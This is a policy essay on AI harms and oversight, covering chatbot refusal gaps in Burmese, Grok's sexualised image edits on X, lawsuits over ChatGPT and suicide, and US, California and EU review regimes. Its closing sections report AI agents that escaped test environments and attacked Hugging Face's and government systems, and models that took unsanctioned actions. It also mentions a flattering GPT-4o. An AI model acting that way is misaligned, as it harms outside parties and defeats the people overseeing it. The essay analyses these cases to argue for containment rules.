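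That test is old and did not include Burmese, so it can't show how well current models behave in Myanmar. Some developers now check more languages. Thinking Machines, for example, tested Inkling in 17 languages. But Human Rights Myanmar expects the problem to persist because very little of models' training text is in any of the country's languages.

A small difference in refusal rates between languages can have a large effect. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in English and 80% in Burmese, it gives 20 times as many harmful answers per request in Burmese. Developers could measure this before a release by sending the same requests in every language they support and having native speakers judge the answers. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a company is repeating Facebook's mistake.

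Human Rights Myanmar also wants companies to consult independent experts before they deploy AI in a conflict zone. Under its proposal, permission to run each system would expire automatically, and the company would need new evidence about the system's effects to renew it. Automatic expiry is sensible, but it would work only for a hosted service.

### Grok on X

The clearest case of generative AI and a social network together causing harm came at the end of December 2025. The social network X made it easy for users to edit any picture posted there with Grok, the AI model of X's owner, xAI. Many people used it to make women appear undressed in ordinary photographs they had posted of themselves, and the edited images appeared publicly in the replies.

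The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. It based these estimates on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had produced on X in that period.

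The total includes images of people in swimwear and underwear. The group did not check which images came from real photographs or whether the people in them had consented, so the number of victims is unknown. It could still be very large even if only a small fraction of the 3 million images showed real people who had not consented. The estimate for children is less precise than the total because the sample apparently contained only about 100 such images.

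On 9 January, X limited the feature to paying subscribers, who could still make such images. On 14 January, the company announced that it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. This main correction took more than two weeks.

People could already make such pictures with open-weight image models, as Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in 2024. Grok removed the need to find and install software, and X supplied an audience that often included the victim. The added harm came mostly from how the company designed the product and from its placement on X. Keeping the model's weights secret would not have prevented this, but the company could have tested the editing tool on pictures of clothed people before launch and seen what it would do.

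### Harm to chatbots' own users

In the Myanmar and election cases, harm spread from one person to many others, but some of the most serious accusations against AI companies concern conversations that nobody else saw at the time.

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had killed himself sued OpenAI in California (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still give dangerous answers later in a long conversation.

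Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits. A court would have to decide whether ChatGPT caused the alleged harm.

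OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, so the figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. But with this many users, a fault affecting only one in a thousand conversations with suicidal users could reach over 1,000 people a week.

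Harris and Raskin drew on the history of social media to predict a race for intimacy, and the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a step in that direction. A review that looked only for disinformation and incitement, the social media harms people cite most often, would have missed the flattery.

### Predictions and outcomes

| Prediction from social media's history | What has happened | Strength of the evidence |
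|---|---|---|
| Cheap AI disinformation will decide elections | AI advertisements became common in the 2026 midterms, but nobody has shown that they changed a result | Strong for the growth in use, weak for any effect on votes |
| Covert campaigns will use AI to reach huge audiences | Many operators tried, and most reached few people unless they had state media or got into real news outlets | Moderate, because companies see only the operations they catch |
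| Personal data will make propaganda far more persuasive | Chatbots persuade well in conversation, but personal data added less than one point | Strong in experiments, weak for real campaigns |
| Incitement will spread in languages that companies neglect | GPT-4's safeguards failed far more often in some languages, and AI videos preceded one attack on refugees | Strong for the gap in 2023, weak for current models and for causing violence |
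| A network that spreads content will magnify harm | Grok produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days | Strong for the scale, weaker for the number of victims |
| Competition for attention will harm users | OpenAI released and withdrew a flattering model, and families and states have sued over suicides and delusions | Strong for the flattery, unsettled for the deaths and delusions |

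## Who checks a company's decision to release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines tested their own models before releasing them and chose which outsiders could help. People often cite social media as a warning that a company can shut out the outsiders it chose to let in.

### How platforms closed their data

Belli recalls that around 2017, social media companies began to realise their products might harm society, and let some researchers see internal data. No American law required them to continue. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying how political advertisers targeted its users. In 2023 Twitter ended academics' free access to its data interface and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking what spread on Facebook and Instagram.

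The New York University team had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook said it was protecting people's privacy. Companies have reason to be careful, since Cambridge Analytica got its data from an academic's app. But Facebook was also deciding whether researchers who might embarrass it could continue their research.

The EU responded by giving researchers a legal right to data in its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Belli, who worked on the data access rules in 2024, explains that the right covers public and private data for research on systemic risks, such as threats to elections. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data safe. The regulator then tells the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask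 for changes, but the regulator decides. This deals with the privacy problem better than relying on a company's goodwill, because the regulator judges which researchers are trustworthy.

### Why chatbots are harder to audit

Researchers can learn a lot about a social network's recommender system by collecting the public posts it shows people, but only the user and the company see each conversation with a chatbot.

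Outsiders can test a chatbot by opening accounts and posing as users, as Raskin did with Snapchat's. These tests show what the chatbot can do, but not how often real users encounter the same behavior. A test account also lacks the months of earlier conversations that may influence how a chatbot responds to a long-standing user.

The alternative is to ask users to donate their conversations, which Belli says makes an audit slow and difficult. Suppose a dangerous answer occurs in one conversation in 10,000. If these answers were spread evenly, 300 volunteers who each donated 100 conversations would give researchers a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they all went to the one user in 1,000 who is in a mental health crisis, the 300 volunteers would have only about a 26% chance of including such a person. Someone in crisis may also be especially unwilling to share a transcript.

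A company that hosts a chatbot can search every conversation it has stored. OpenAI used such records to estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, so nobody outside the company can check the estimate. A law modelled on the Digital Services Act could let vetted researchers run their own counts on the company's computers and take away only the totals, though this would work only for hosted chatbots.

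### Voluntary reviews in the United States

American officials can examine a model before its release if the developer agrees. The Commerce Department's testing centre has had partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that the new agreements cover tests before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. This lets testers find capabilities that a model's refusals might otherwise hide.

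On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that two security agencies will use classified tests to identify models with advanced hacking abilities. The government also asks to help choose which partners get early access. The order rules out any compulsory licence or advance approval, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) states that officials cannot use it to block a launch.

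Even so, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) calls the order a major change from a hands-off policy. Trump had recently backed away from an earlier draft, which Claude Mythos had partly inspired.

Thirty days is enough to run many tests of hacking ability, but the order doesn't cover other faults, such as GPT-4o's flattery or Grok's image editing.

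The government has other ways to stop a model. Ten days after the order, it imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both. MacCarthy calls the review programme voluntary in name only, because any company that refuses to cooperate must fear this kind of response. That fear gives the reviews some force, but a company can't know in advance which result would lead to a penalty.

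### The unpublished framework

The order set a deadline of 1 August for a framework setting out how the reviews would work. The White House met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials would meet companies the next day to discuss it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

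There is a fair argument for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could train a model to pass them and criminals might learn from them. That argument doesn't justify hiding the rest, and officials could publish who runs the tests, how long they take and what happens when a model does badly. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warnings that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Without published rules, neither a small developer nor the government can show whether this is happening.

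### The September accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point agreement at the White House. They promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough authority to prevent hacking by the models, accept independent assessments, and have a board committee review the results. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the agreement has no enforcement mechanism and that Trump, who opposes federal legislation, called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an invitation for companies to press ahead and police themselves.

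The agreement had no dates until December, when the companies settled on some with the government's Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its name reflects an order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

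By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

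The deadlines are an improvement because anyone can now see whether a company has missed one. But a company could meet all of them and still release a dangerous model in February, while its auditor was still working. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, and writes the standards a month after hiring the auditor.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so it could gain from stricter rules on who may conduct them, but the question is a good one. Companies also pay the accountants who check their finances, but those accountants follow standards their clients did not write, and in many countries a regulator inspects their work.

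The government's testers may not be fully independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House asked officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, to report informally to a White House office. Informal reporting doesn't prove that anyone has changed a result, but it gives political staff an opportunity to influence results before the public sees them.

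### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. The state can fine a developer for breaking the law or its own framework, but the developer does not need permission to release a model.

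Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The power to restrict market access matters more for a release decision, because a rich company might accept a fine to launch early.

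Belli objects that both laws depend mainly on self-assessment. The developer defines harmful behaviour, chooses the test, runs it and publishes a safety framework that no third party has to confirm. Under EU food law, national authorities take their own samples and have emergency procedures for unsafe products. The criticism fits California's law better than the EU's, since the Commission can now run its own evaluations. But the Commission has many models to watch, so in most cases it will still rely on what developers tell it.

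| Arrangement | Who can examine a model before release? | Can anyone outside the company stop it? | Who sets the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Government testers, for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Not under the order | The government, through classified tests |
| US export controls | Nobody, since they are not a review | In effect, as Anthropic found in June 2026 | The government, case by case |
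| September accord | An auditor the company hires | No | Largely each company |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | No, but the state can impose fines | Largely each company |
| EU AI Act | The developer, with no advance approval needed | Yes, the Commission can restrict access to the EU market | The law in outline, the developer in much of the detail |

### Whether reviews should cover open-weight models

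The American framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, attribute this to three unnamed people familiar with the policy, and note that open models don't yet match the best American closed ones. MacCarthy thinks the exemption came partly from a campaign that the chipmaker Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies ran in response to officials' suggestions that the government might restrict Chinese open models.

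MacCarthy agrees with the campaign that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that this doesn't justify exempting them from review. Meta offered its model Muse Spark 1.1 as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the exemption, Meta could avoid a review of the newer model by publishing its weights.

Reviews should include open-weight models, and reviewers should test them without their safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers the objection that a review would be pointless because users can remove whatever safeguards the reviewers approved. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also remove safeguards from closed models. That is true but not a strong reply, since a closed model's host can notice the attempt and close the account.

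Another objection is that a government can't enforce a ban on a model that fails. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that most people need a site such as Hugging Face to find the weights, or a company such as Amazon to run them, and both are subject to American law. He compares such a ban with gun control, which many governments consider worthwhile even though some criminals still get guns.

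Enforcement of this kind would work best against very large models, which few people can run without renting computers. It would do little about a model that fits on a laptop, and a foreign government could ignore it. MacCarthy therefore wants an agreement with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. He would require every model to pass a safety review before entering the American market, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take part.

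The exemption is hard to defend because a review of an open-weight model is useful mainly before publication. RAND also found that most families of open-weight models met none of its four testing criteria, which suggests that developers won't make up for the missing review themselves. Supporters of the exemption are right that reviews could burden small developers whose models pose little danger. A capability threshold would address this more precisely by exempting weak models, whether open or closed. The EU's AI Act takes roughly this approach, sparing open-source models some of the paperwork unless they are capable enough to pose a systemic risk.

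### Harm before any release

All these checks concern a model that a company is about to offer to other people. In 2026, AI agents caused harm while companies were still testing them. OpenAI models that were supposed to be solving security exercises escaped a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) also mentions attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States, and cites a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong. That figure is a poor measure of the damage because it may include many trivial cases.

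A developer could do harm with an agent that can use a computer without ever releasing it, because the agent may act on the outside world as soon as someone switches it on. The history of social media offers no real equivalent. A social network with no users can't spread a rumour, so Facebook's engineers could test a new feature privately without endangering anyone in Myanmar.

MacCarthy and Beier conclude that governments should regulate development as well as release. They reason that developers can't ensure a model will behave as intended, because alignment is still unsolved, and can't guarantee its containment, because every closed test environment has weaknesses. It would be safest to postpone dangerous experiments until better controls exist, but no company wants to slow down alone. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the creation of research rules based on scientific evidence.

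This is a good argument for rules on testing, though MacCarthy and Beier overstate how clearly the incidents preceded release. Selected customers already had Mythos 5 when the UK's AI Security Institute recorded the model's unsanctioned actions. Meta disclosed in August that Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's systems during a test, by which time the model had been on sale for weeks. A release review that included a well-contained test of how a model behaves when it works alone might still have helped in cases like these.

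Those two cases also show that outside checks carry risks. A government institute ran the tests of Mythos 5, and MacCarthy reports that Muse Spark reached the internet because an independent testing company made a configuration error. To look for dangerous abilities, testers have to give a model difficult tasks, sometimes with its safeguards removed. If governments demand more of these tests without setting containment rules, they could cause more incidents. The rules should therefore bind auditors and government testers as well as developers. They could require testers to isolate the model, monitor it continuously, be able to stop it at once, and report any escape.

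A laboratory may also ignore warnings from its staff, as Facebook did with warnings about Myanmar. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns months before the attack on Hugging Face, while executives pressed for faster testing. SB 53 already requires developers to consider catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Its protection for employees could help such concerns reach the state, but the law doesn't give the state power to approve or stop an experiment.

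The first major test of existing law may come in Europe. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters.

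Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption prevents the European Commission from regulating pre-release testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that the exemption still applies because it did not intend to test its agents on Hugging Face's systems. The Commission could reply that the agents acted in the real world regardless of OpenAI's intent. If the companies win that argument, the EU will be able to restrict a model once it is on the market but will need a new law to cover what the model does before then.

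People can also sue after they are harmed. Duball reports that plaintiffs in a California class action accuse OpenAI of breaking the state's computer fraud law in the attack on Hugging Face. They argue, citing SB 53, that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously. If they succeed, every developer will have a financial reason to contain its tests, including tests of models it never plans to release.
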